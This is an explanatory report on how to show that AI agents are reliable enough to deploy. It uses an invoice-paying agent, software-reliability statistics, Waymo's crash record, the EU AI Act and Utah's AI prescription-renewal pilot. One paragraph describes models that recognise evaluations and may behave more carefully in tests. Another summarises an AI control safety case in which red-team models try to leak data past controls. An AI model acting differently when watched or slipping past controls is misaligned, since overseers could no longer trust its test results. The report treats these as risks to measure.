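For a limit of 0.1%, this gives 2,995 payments, which is under four months of work. Five nines would take about 300,000 payments, or 30 years.

A clean run of this length supports the claim with 95% confidence, meaning that an agent over the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the agent meets the limit also depends on how likely it was to do so before the trial, so it may not be 95%.

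Each failure makes the trial longer:

| Lost payments in the trial | Payments needed to support 0.1% | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | under 4 months |
| 1 | 4,700 | 6 months |
| 2 | 6,300 | 8 months |
| 3 | 7,800 | 9 months |

Before the trial starts, the company has to decide how many failures it will allow. If it plans for 3,000 payments but extends the trial to 4,700 when one goes wrong, the chance of passing an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

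A trial that allows no failures also rejects many good agents:

| Agent's true rate of lost payments | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% |
| 0.05% | 22% |
| 0.01% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 97% |

An agent is therefore unlikely to pass when it first becomes good enough. On the log-logistic curve with a four-month doubling time, agents reach 99.9% in September 2028 and 99.99% in December 2029. A trial of the 99.99% agent would end in April 2030, with about a three in four chance of success. The company could instead start in February 2029 with an agent that loses 0.05% of payments. But to give that agent an 80% chance of passing, the company would have to run about 19,400 payments and allow up to 12 losses, which would take until early 2031. If the company can test only on new payments, it would take at least a year and a half after agents reach 99.9% to show that one has.

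### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Two papers from 1993 explain why this approach fails for the most demanding requirements. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a NASA-style requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets this requirement fails once every 10 billion hours on average. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

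Butler and Finelli then examined two ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs and use a reliability growth model to extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the failure rate fell to 0.08% per input after six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have separately written programs vote, and to multiply their failure rates. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no joint failures, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. Proving independence can therefore take as much testing as proving that the whole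 system is reliable.

The payments company could make the same mistake with its checks. The agent might handle 299 payments without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most 1%. Clerks might then catch all 29 errors planted to test them, which supports a catch rate of at least 90%. Only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the agent's own do these 328 cases together support a residual failure rate of at most 0.1%, and at somewhat lower confidence, since either claim could be wrong. The company can't check that condition using the 299 payments, because they included no real failures.

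In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) model an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability. After a period without failures, this observer would give only a 50% chance to another failure-free period of the same length. A year of perfect payments would give the company even odds of a second perfect year. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see a billion failure-free hours. Strong prior evidence can reduce the testing needed, but after a short test, most of the observer's confidence comes from that prior evidence.

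They also found diminishing returns from testing in data from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, so later fixes remove faults that rarely caused failures.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the software's surroundings so that it doesn't need to be so reliable. They cite British nuclear guidance that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one in 10,000 demands.

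These arguments are much weaker against a requirement of three nines per payment. Butler and Finelli also make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. The payments agent is such a system. If it takes six minutes per payment, 100 copies could process last year's 10,000 invoices in ten hours, using a dummy payment system. The supply of realistic invoices with known correct answers would then limit testing. To test for five nines, the company would need 30 years of its own records or one year of records from 30 similar companies.

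### The miles a driverless car would need

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, applied the sample-size formula to cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. (Waymo's driverless cars have since covered tens of millions of miles, according to figures cited by IIHS, an American road safety institute.)

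Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If it were 5% lower, the trial would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety before release by test driving alone, and they recommend adding simulation, focused testing and pilot programs.

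The payments company would have the same trouble if it had to prove that the agent was slightly better than its clerks, who lose 0.04% of payments. If the agent's true loss rate were 20% lower than theirs, Kalra and Paddock's formula implies that the company would have to test it on about 309,000 payments, which would take 31 years. Showing that the agent loses at most 0.1% of payments would take only four months.

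### Starting from prior confidence

The company will usually know something about the agent before the trial, perhaps from earlier versions or from limits built into the payment software. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior and combine it with the test results. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but few people can justify that much detail. When a trial has no failures, those details can strongly affect the answer.

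Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and uses the one that gives the least confidence. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below a limit *q* is at least

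θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)^*n*].

Zhao and colleagues set a goal for driverless cars of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. An assessor who started out 90% confident that the cars met this goal would need to see 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that they were at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who started out only 10% confident would need 476 million miles, more than RAND's 275 million.

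Suppose the payments company sets a goal of 0.01% lost payments, ten times better than its limit:

| Confidence before the trial that the agent meets the goal | Clean payments needed for 95% confidence in the 0.1% limit |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Starting with 90% confidence shortens the trial from almost four months to one, but that confidence is hard to justify. Under a simple rule from Littlewood and Strigini, if all *n* of a developer's earlier products succeeded, the next one has a probability of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) of succeeding. The vendor would need eight successes out of eight to justify 90%, and the new agent would have to be similar to the earlier products.

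A single failure also makes the trial much longer under this method. If the company assumes that no agent can lose fewer than one payment in a million, one loss raises the required number of payments from 830 to about 7,700. In the worst-case prior, a good agent almost never fails, so one failure is strong evidence that the agent isn't good. The method also can't support any claim stricter than the goal, however long the trial. A researcher who worked on a follow-up to the RAND report acknowledges in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list discussion, that strong claims remain hard to prove.

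### Testing hard cases and extrapolating from the worst

The company receives about 20 forged notices of new bank details a year, so a trial of 3,000 ordinary payments would contain about six. An agent that accepted 39% of forgeries would still have a 5% chance of rejecting all six.

The company can learn much more by writing its own forgeries. If the agent rejects 59 out of 59, that supports a failure rate of at most 5% per attempt, and the test might take a few days instead of three years. At 20 attempts a year, the agent would lose at most one payment a year to fraud on average, which leaves nine of the ten tolerable losses for ordinary mistakes. The company would still need about 3,300 clean ordinary payments to show that those mistakes are rare enough. Oversampling hard cases therefore shortens the whole demonstration only if they cause most of the failures or if other evidence covers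 the easy cases.

The forgeries also have to be as convincing as real ones. For a related reason, Littlewood and Strigini consider stress tests of software more useful for finding faults than for measuring reliability. An engineer can overload a bridge and infer that it will hold a normal load, but software has no single scale of stress, so passing a strange test doesn't guarantee success on an ordinary input.

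Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst cases in the test. In 2025, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would do something unwanted, such as help a user make a dangerous chemical. They found that the highest probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could fit the pattern in a small test and extend it to the much larger number in real use. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

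For the payments company, testing 300 invoices might then help forecast failures across 300,000. The method uses more information than a count of failures, since even an invoice that the agent gets wrong once in 500 runs is a warning. But measuring such small probabilities can take many runs per invoice. The forecast also assumes that future invoices come from the same mix as the test, whereas fraudsters look for the worst case. The method seems better suited to warning the company about rare failures than to proving that the agent is 99.999% reliable.

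### How a clean trial can mislead

The sample-size formula assumes that every payment is an independent test. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 300 suppliers, and the agent gets either all or none of a supplier's invoices right. The trial then has only 300 independent results, and a run without errors supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, which is ten times too high.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended conservative Bayesian inference to tests whose results may be correlated. Failures can cluster because conditions suddenly become harder or because one error corrupts the software's internal state. Salako and Zhao found that a trial with no failures can justify less confidence than a trial with a few, because a clean run may only mean that a cluster hasn't started yet, while a few isolated failures suggest that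 failures don't cluster. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can end up with even less after a long clean run.

If the vendor replaces the model every three months, a four-month trial on new payments never finishes. The company can rerun its stored invoices, keep the old version, or carry over some of the earlier evidence. Suppose it has completed the 830 clean payments that a starting confidence of 90% requires. Under the method of Zhao and colleagues, it needs about 240 more if it is 99% sure that the new version is no worse. If it is only 80% sure, it needs about 2,200 more, which exceeds the 830 it would need if it tested the new version from scratch, starting with 90% confidence that it meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues explain a similar result for cars: knowing that a new version is probably no worse than the old one is weaker evidence than knowing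 that it is probably good enough.

Grading errors can also hide failures, as they did in some benchmarks. If the company notices only half of its lost payments during the trial, 3,000 apparently clean payments support a limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%. Vague records can mislead too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examined logs that show when a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. Assessors using such logs could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to be cautious. The payments company should therefore record whether each failure blocked an honest supplier or paid a fraudster.

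A larger sample won't help if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that leading models could often tell test transcripts from real ones. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Both models and people found tests of agents easier to recognize than tests of chatbots. A model that recognizes a test won't necessarily change its behavior. But if the payments agent is more careful with a dummy bank account, even a test of 300,000 dummy payments will underestimate how often it fails with real ones.

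The company can reduce this risk by giving the agent real invoices and having a clerk approve each payment without the agent being able to tell. It should then compare the results with those from the dummy system. A large difference, whatever its cause, would be a reason to distrust the dummy results.

### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller claims, each with its own support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes conservative Bayesian inference as one way to support a claim about a driverless car's failure rate.

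*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, applies the idea to AI agents. Its main claim is that a hypothetical agent working inside an AI company won't leak sensitive information. For evidence, a team of testers deliberately builds models that try to leak data past the company's controls. The argument depends on three claims: the testers brought out the models' full ability to leak data, the controls work at least as well in real use as in the tests, and the company extrapolates cautiously from the test results. The example shows how to organize the evidence, but it doesn't show that any real agent is safe.

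The payments company's case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loses at most 0.09% of ordinary payments | 3,330 past invoices without a loss | New suppliers send unfamiliar invoices |
| It accepts at most 5% of forged notices | 59 realistic forgeries, all rejected | Fraudsters write better ones |
| It can't send a whole payment run to one account | The bank refuses test payments above the daily total | Someone raises the total |
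| The agent in use is the one that the company tested | The vendor keeps the version fixed | The vendor changes it without notice |

Writing out the assumptions shows which ones more testing can't address. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating the chance that an assumption is true and, to be cautious, assuming that the system fails whenever it is false. If the company is 95% confident in its results under trial conditions, but only 90% confident that those conditions match real use, it should be about 85% confident overall. A longer trial could raise that to 90% at most.

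The company can check whether its tests match real use by starting small. Salako and Muhammad describe a method for driverless cars, developed by Bishop and colleagues, in which the operator limits the risk at first and expands use as the record of safe operation grows. The company could at first let the agent pay only invoices under $500 by itself, then raise the limit in steps. A clean record on small invoices wouldn't prove that the agent can handle large ones, which attract more determined fraudsters, so the company would still need to test it against better forgeries before each increase.

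## What the record of driverless cars shows

Driverless cars worked in demonstrations long before they could work unattended. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy took what he calls a perfect drive around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. That was 34 years after the Carnegie Mellon truck and about six years after Karpathy's drive.

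Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described both demonstrations to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He doesn't think the wait is over, because he uses "self-driving" to mean driverless cars so common that people no longer need a driver's license.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Karpathy remembers thinking after his ride that driverless cars were very close. Some well-known forecasts from those years were just as optimistic, and more recent forecasts of Waymo's growth have also been too optimistic. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that Waymo's weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every five months, and projected a million by early 2026. The next doubling took 13 months, reaching 500,000 rides a week in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety*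 (2026). At the earlier growth rate, Waymo would have reached about 1.5 million by then, three times the actual number.

Waymo then opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

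| Date of forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will have driverless cars within five years | Public rides began in one city in 2020 |
| 2014 | Karpathy, as he recalls it: very close | The same, six years later |
| 2019 | Elon Musk of Tesla: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | None in 2020 |
| 2025 | eWeek: a million Waymo rides a week by early 2026 | 500,000 in May 2026 |
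| Late 2025 | Waymo: first San Diego riders in mid-2026 | Public opening in September 2026 |
| May 2026 | Waymo: freeway rides to resume "soon" | Resumed after ten weeks, stopped again in November |
| May 2026 | Waymo: a million paid rides a week during 2026 | 357,000 a week in California in September |

Waymo's forecasts of its own next step were off by weeks or months, while forecasts for the technology as a whole were off by years. The older forecasts in the table are a biased sample, though, because people mostly remember forecasts that failed badly.

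### What Waymo's mileage can settle

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages. The intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is exact.

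| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, weighted toward the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most. Police reports miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human figure in the last row to compensate. It doesn't adjust the other two rows, so those comparisons probably make Waymo look slightly worse than it is.

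Waymo has driven enough miles on ordinary streets to show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, including serious ones. It is still unclear whether they cause fewer deaths, and Waymo says it has driven too little to compare deaths separately. Its total is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure was for a fleet with no deaths. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven much less, and it is weak evidence about serious crashes in any one new city. In Atlanta, Waymo has had none where human drivers would have had about two, but that difference could easily be luck.

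Three serious crashes are also so few that missing records could change the result. Waymo takes the severity from the police report, and if it can't get the report in time, it marks the severity as unknown. Three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

Another objection is that many of the cars are empty. Hubbard calculates that 47.9% of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 had no rider aboard, whereas a car with a human driver always has at least one person in it who could be injured. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for injuries in general, but a weaker one for serious injuries, which are too rare for a similar check.

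The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo acknowledges that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for such drivers. Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re worked on that research with Waymo.

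Outside researchers have checked parts of the record. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, staff at the road safety institute IIHS decided for themselves which crashes a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS isn't fully independent of Waymo, which lists it among its research partners. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it can't show how often the cars crash. Its results agree with Waymo's finding that crashes at intersections fell the most.

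### One condition at a time

A driverless car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may operate. Waymo has extended this domain in stages, offering rides in one city in 2020, five in late 2025 and 14 in September 2026. It also expands within cities. Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, that Waymo had added this area in about a week. Regulators also grant permission in stages. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved one expansion in August, six and a half months after Waymo applied.

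Bad weather has forced Waymo to restrict its service. In April 2026, an empty car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. Waymo excluded more of the roads where such floods were likely the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, and it recalled 3,791 vehicles for a software fix. But in May another car got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta, and Waymo suspended service in five southern cities, The Next Web reported. The cars remain largely untested in snow, since none of the five areas in Waymo's safety data gets much of it, but Denver will provide a test.

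Freeways have been harder still. Waymo stopped all freeway rides in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists 13 incidents involving closed freeway work zones, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Rides resumed at the end of July after a software update, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). After further incidents, California barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation on 11 November (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026). The company then stopped freeway rides nationwide, having offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

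Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. Thirteen failures are very few by comparison, but they all came from one rare kind of zone. The payments company has the same problem with forged bank details.

A forecast that names one year for driverless cars can therefore be right about streets in Phoenix and wrong about freeways in Los Angeles. The payments company would do better to forecast each kind of invoice separately. Its forecast might look like this:

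| Kind of invoice | Share of invoices | Agent pays unattended from |
|---|---|---|
| Under $500, to the account on file | 50% | 2028 |
| Larger, to the account on file | 36% | 2030 |
| Foreign currency | 10% | 2032 |
| New or changed bank details | 4% | no date |

In this forecast, the agent handles half of the invoices in 2028 and 96% in 2032, and the company can check each row as its date arrives. The forecast also has to specify how long the agent must keep working to count as deployed. Waymo's second spell of freeway service lasted three and a half months, so it would not count under a rule that required six months without a suspension.

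### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy attributes the long wait to the effort that each nine of reliability takes. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work," he told Patel. The Princeton group also expects each further nine to take as much effort as the last. Karpathy estimates, without much confidence, that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. That is somewhat slower than the 19 months per nine that METR's curves imply for software agents.

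Testing the claim would require a single measure of failure that fell tenfold at least twice, and a record of the work each fall took. Waymo's public data don't show even one tenfold fall. The company had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million driverless miles and about 46 in the next 200 million. The rate roughly halved, from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, which is a third of a nine. For its first million miles, Waymo (2023) reported two crashes of the kind police would normally record. IIHS's later count works out at 1.3 per million miles, but two crashes are too few to show a trend.

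Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes has hardly grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites a reduction of 80% over the first 7.1 million miles, and the figure is now 82%. Taken literally, this would mean that progress has almost stopped.

Waymo's driving has probably kept improving even if its crash rate has not, because crash rates include other people's mistakes. Of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions, a type that fell by only 48%. In some of these, a human driver presumably hit the Waymo from behind, and better software can prevent only some of those crashes. Crashes that involve no other vehicle are a better measure of the car's own driving. Human drivers would have had 54 such crashes with an airbag deployment, and Waymo had none. Waymo also keeps expanding into new areas, so its average failure rate can stay level while its cars improve on every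 street where they already drove.

Other measures have moved at different speeds. Hubbard reports that collisions of any severity in California fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the cars drove 18% farther. Collisions per mile therefore improved by about a quarter of a nine in three months. Over the same period, the rate at which cars needed help from Waymo's remote staff didn't change.

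The public record therefore fits a slow climb in reliability, one nine at a time, but it can't show that each nine takes equal work. Karpathy's claim is best treated as the judgment of someone who worked on self-driving at a company that was then still trying to remove the driver.

People also supply some of the reliability. Waymo's remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. Karpathy suspects that the industry has moved the human operator out of sight instead of removing the job, though he says he doesn't know the details of Waymo's system. Waymo says its staff give a car information when it requests help, and that an outside audit found that its remote assistance program follows industry best practice. Either way, the cars went into service while needing help about once every 200 miles. A payments agent that passed 4% of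 invoices to a clerk could also go into service, provided it could identify the invoices that needed one.

### How far the comparison holds

Patel objected that much of the decade went into teaching cars to perceive the road and cope with unfamiliar scenes, while language models already come with broad knowledge, and that a new copy of an agent costs far less than a new car. Karpathy agreed that software spreads much more easily than anything physical, but he doubted how much general ability language models get without further work, since they still make many mistakes.

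Software agents have other advantages. The payments company can test an agent on last year's invoices a thousand times with no money at risk, while a car eventually has to drive on a real road. The company can also restrict the agent to accounts on file, and a bank can hold its payments for two days, whereas a driving mistake can cause a collision immediately. Agents are also improving faster. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled every 20 months, compared with about every four months for the best agents on METR's own tasks.

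The payments company also needs fewer nines than a driverless car. A Waymo ride with a passenger averages 4.25 miles in California. At the human crash rate in Waymo's data, people would have an injury crash about once in 62,000 trips of that length, so human drivers achieve nearly five nines per trip. The company needs three nines per payment. At Tesla's rough pace, gaining the difference of almost two nines would take three to four and a half years.

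Some differences make the problem harder for agents than for cars. Driving is one job, and Karpathy points out that software engineering involves a much wider range of tasks. This objection mostly doesn't apply to an agent that only pays invoices, but it does apply to one that runs a finance department. Karpathy also argues that mistakes in software can do almost unlimited harm, for example by leaking millions of people's Social Security numbers.

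Software agents' failures are also harder to see than those of cars. A crash leaves damage and witnesses, and American regulators require companies to report even minor crashes, which is why outsiders can check Waymo's claims. An agent's payment to the wrong account can go unnoticed for weeks, and companies publish no comparable record of their agents' mistakes. Software agents might therefore become reliable sooner than cars did, but it might take longer to demonstrate that they are reliable.

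Karpathy also asks how people will interfere with AI agents, as they do with Waymos by putting traffic cones on them. For the payments agent, the equivalent is fraud, and fraudsters have much more to gain than pranksters do.

### A base rate from one case

A base rate is how often, or how quickly, something happened in similar cases. To get one from driverless cars, a forecaster has to choose a start and an end:

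| Start | End | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| First self-driving truck, 1986 | Public service in one city, 2020 | 34 years |
| Flawless ride, 2014 | Public service in one city, 2020 | 6 years |
| Flawless ride, 2014 | Service in 14 cities, 2026 | 12 years |
| Flawless ride, 2014 | Cars so common that nobody needs a license | over 12 years so far |

The six-year wait is the closest match for the payments company's question, which is when an agent that already impresses people can do one job in one place. If the company saw a flawless demonstration at the end of 2026, a six-year wait would put deployment at the end of 2032.

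The forecaster can then adjust for faster progress, but only for the part of the wait spent on engineering. Suppose engineering took four of the six years, and testing, permission and caution took the other two. If agents improve five times as fast as driving software, the four years shrink to less than one, and the agent starts work in late 2029. If engineering took only two of the six years, the agent starts in the spring of 2031. Nobody has measured how much of the six years went to engineering.

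The wait also depends on the company. According to a California State Assembly paper, the number of companies with a permit to test cars with a driver aboard has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36. Only three have ever received a permit to deploy cars without a driver. Cruise lost its permit, and the paper describes Waymo as the only company that still has one. The six-year wait was therefore the time until the first of dozens of companies succeeded. A firm that has already committed to one vendor's agent will probably wait longer, and that vendor may never succeed.

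One case deserves little weight. If the waits for different technologies follow an exponential distribution, the simplest assumption for waiting times, then a single observed wait of six years gives a 90% interval for the average wait of 2 to 117 years. Driverless cars are also famous partly because they took so long, and a technology that went from demonstration to routine use in a few months would rarely be studied this way.

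The record of driverless cars is most useful as a check on overconfidence. If the payments company calculates almost no chance that deployment will take more than six years, it should raise that estimate, because driverless cars, the best-documented precedent, took that long to reach their first city. The company has much less reason to change its central estimate.

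## What approval, liability and release decisions add

On the log-logistic curve, the payments company would finish testing a 99.99% agent in April 2030. The agent might not start work that month, because the auditor, the insurer and the board have to agree first. Suppose the auditor takes three months to review the evidence, the insurer takes two, and the board meets once a quarter. If they act one after another, the agent could start as late as December. If all three begin in April, it could start in July, and if they follow the trial while it runs, it could start almost as soon as the trial ends.

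Deployment can also come before an agent has been shown to be reliable. A firm may decide that an unproven agent is worth the risk, or officials may permit limited use to collect evidence of reliability. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the deployment date just by adding a fixed delay to the date when reliability is demonstrated.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has special rules for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety parts of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so the Act probably wouldn't delay the payments agent. The high-risk rules would apply to a similar agent that assessed people's credit.

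The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metric used in the instructions for use, and must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for instance with backups. The article sets no numerical failure rate, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

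Leaving out a number makes sense because the tolerable failure rate depends on the harm, and the Act covers very different uses. But without a number, neither a provider nor a forecaster can calculate in advance whether 99% is enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and note that researchers had paid them little attention.

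The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, suited to each system's risks and autonomy. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, with exceptions for police and border control.

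Article 14 therefore doesn't generally prohibit unattended operation. For a low-risk action, a person who watches a dashboard and can press a stop button might satisfy it, although pressing the button wouldn't reverse a payment already sent.

These duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to these dates. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 includes these amendments and marks no changes to Article 14. A provider that is ready early doesn't have to wait for either date, so neither is a forecast of when agents will be deployed.

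### Utah's prescription renewals

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI system from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their medicine and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent health changes. The system checks the prescription against an outside database, then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new one, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

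State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's waiver runs for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and either the state's AI office or the company Doctronic can end it at any time for any reason. A forecaster has to decide whether use under such a waiver counts as deployment.

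The contract reduces doctors' review in three phases. Although it is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the parties signed it. The right-hand column below, which isn't from the contract, applies the sample-size formula for a trial without failures, at 95% confidence, and counts one renewal per patient.

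| Phase | Patients | Doctors review | Failure rate that a clean record could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | 1.2% |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | 0.24%, counting both phases |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number reviewed |

Utah plans to allow deployment before high reliability has been demonstrated. Unattended operation would begin in Phase Two, when the doctor sees each case only after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. Even a perfect record in the first two phases would not demonstrate three nines (99.9% reliability), which takes about 3,000 cases.

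The later spot checks would be slow to find rare mistakes. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them each month is harmful. Even if doctors recognized every mistake they saw, they would find a harmful renewal about once every 10 months if they reviewed 10% of renewals, and about once every 20 months if they reviewed 5%.

Descriptions of the phases differ. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be a much stronger test. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so doctors would check at least 2,250 renewals before the last class went unattended. But each class would still have only 250 results of its own, and a weakness in one class might not show up in the others.

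The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but not the scores it must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states only that the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before Phase Two begins. Forecasting when Phase Two will begin therefore requires predicting the officials' judgment as well as the system's failure rate.

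Approval decisions have been cautious so far. In January 2026, Becker's described Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah as renewing prescriptions without a doctor's involvement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in Phase One, with a doctor checking every case. A forecaster who took the January headlines to mean unattended use would have been at least seven months too early.

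### What the first results show

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its system's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. The researchers included both of Doctronic's founders. The study also tested urgent care rather than prescription renewal, so it provided little evidence of how often the system would wrongly renew a drug.

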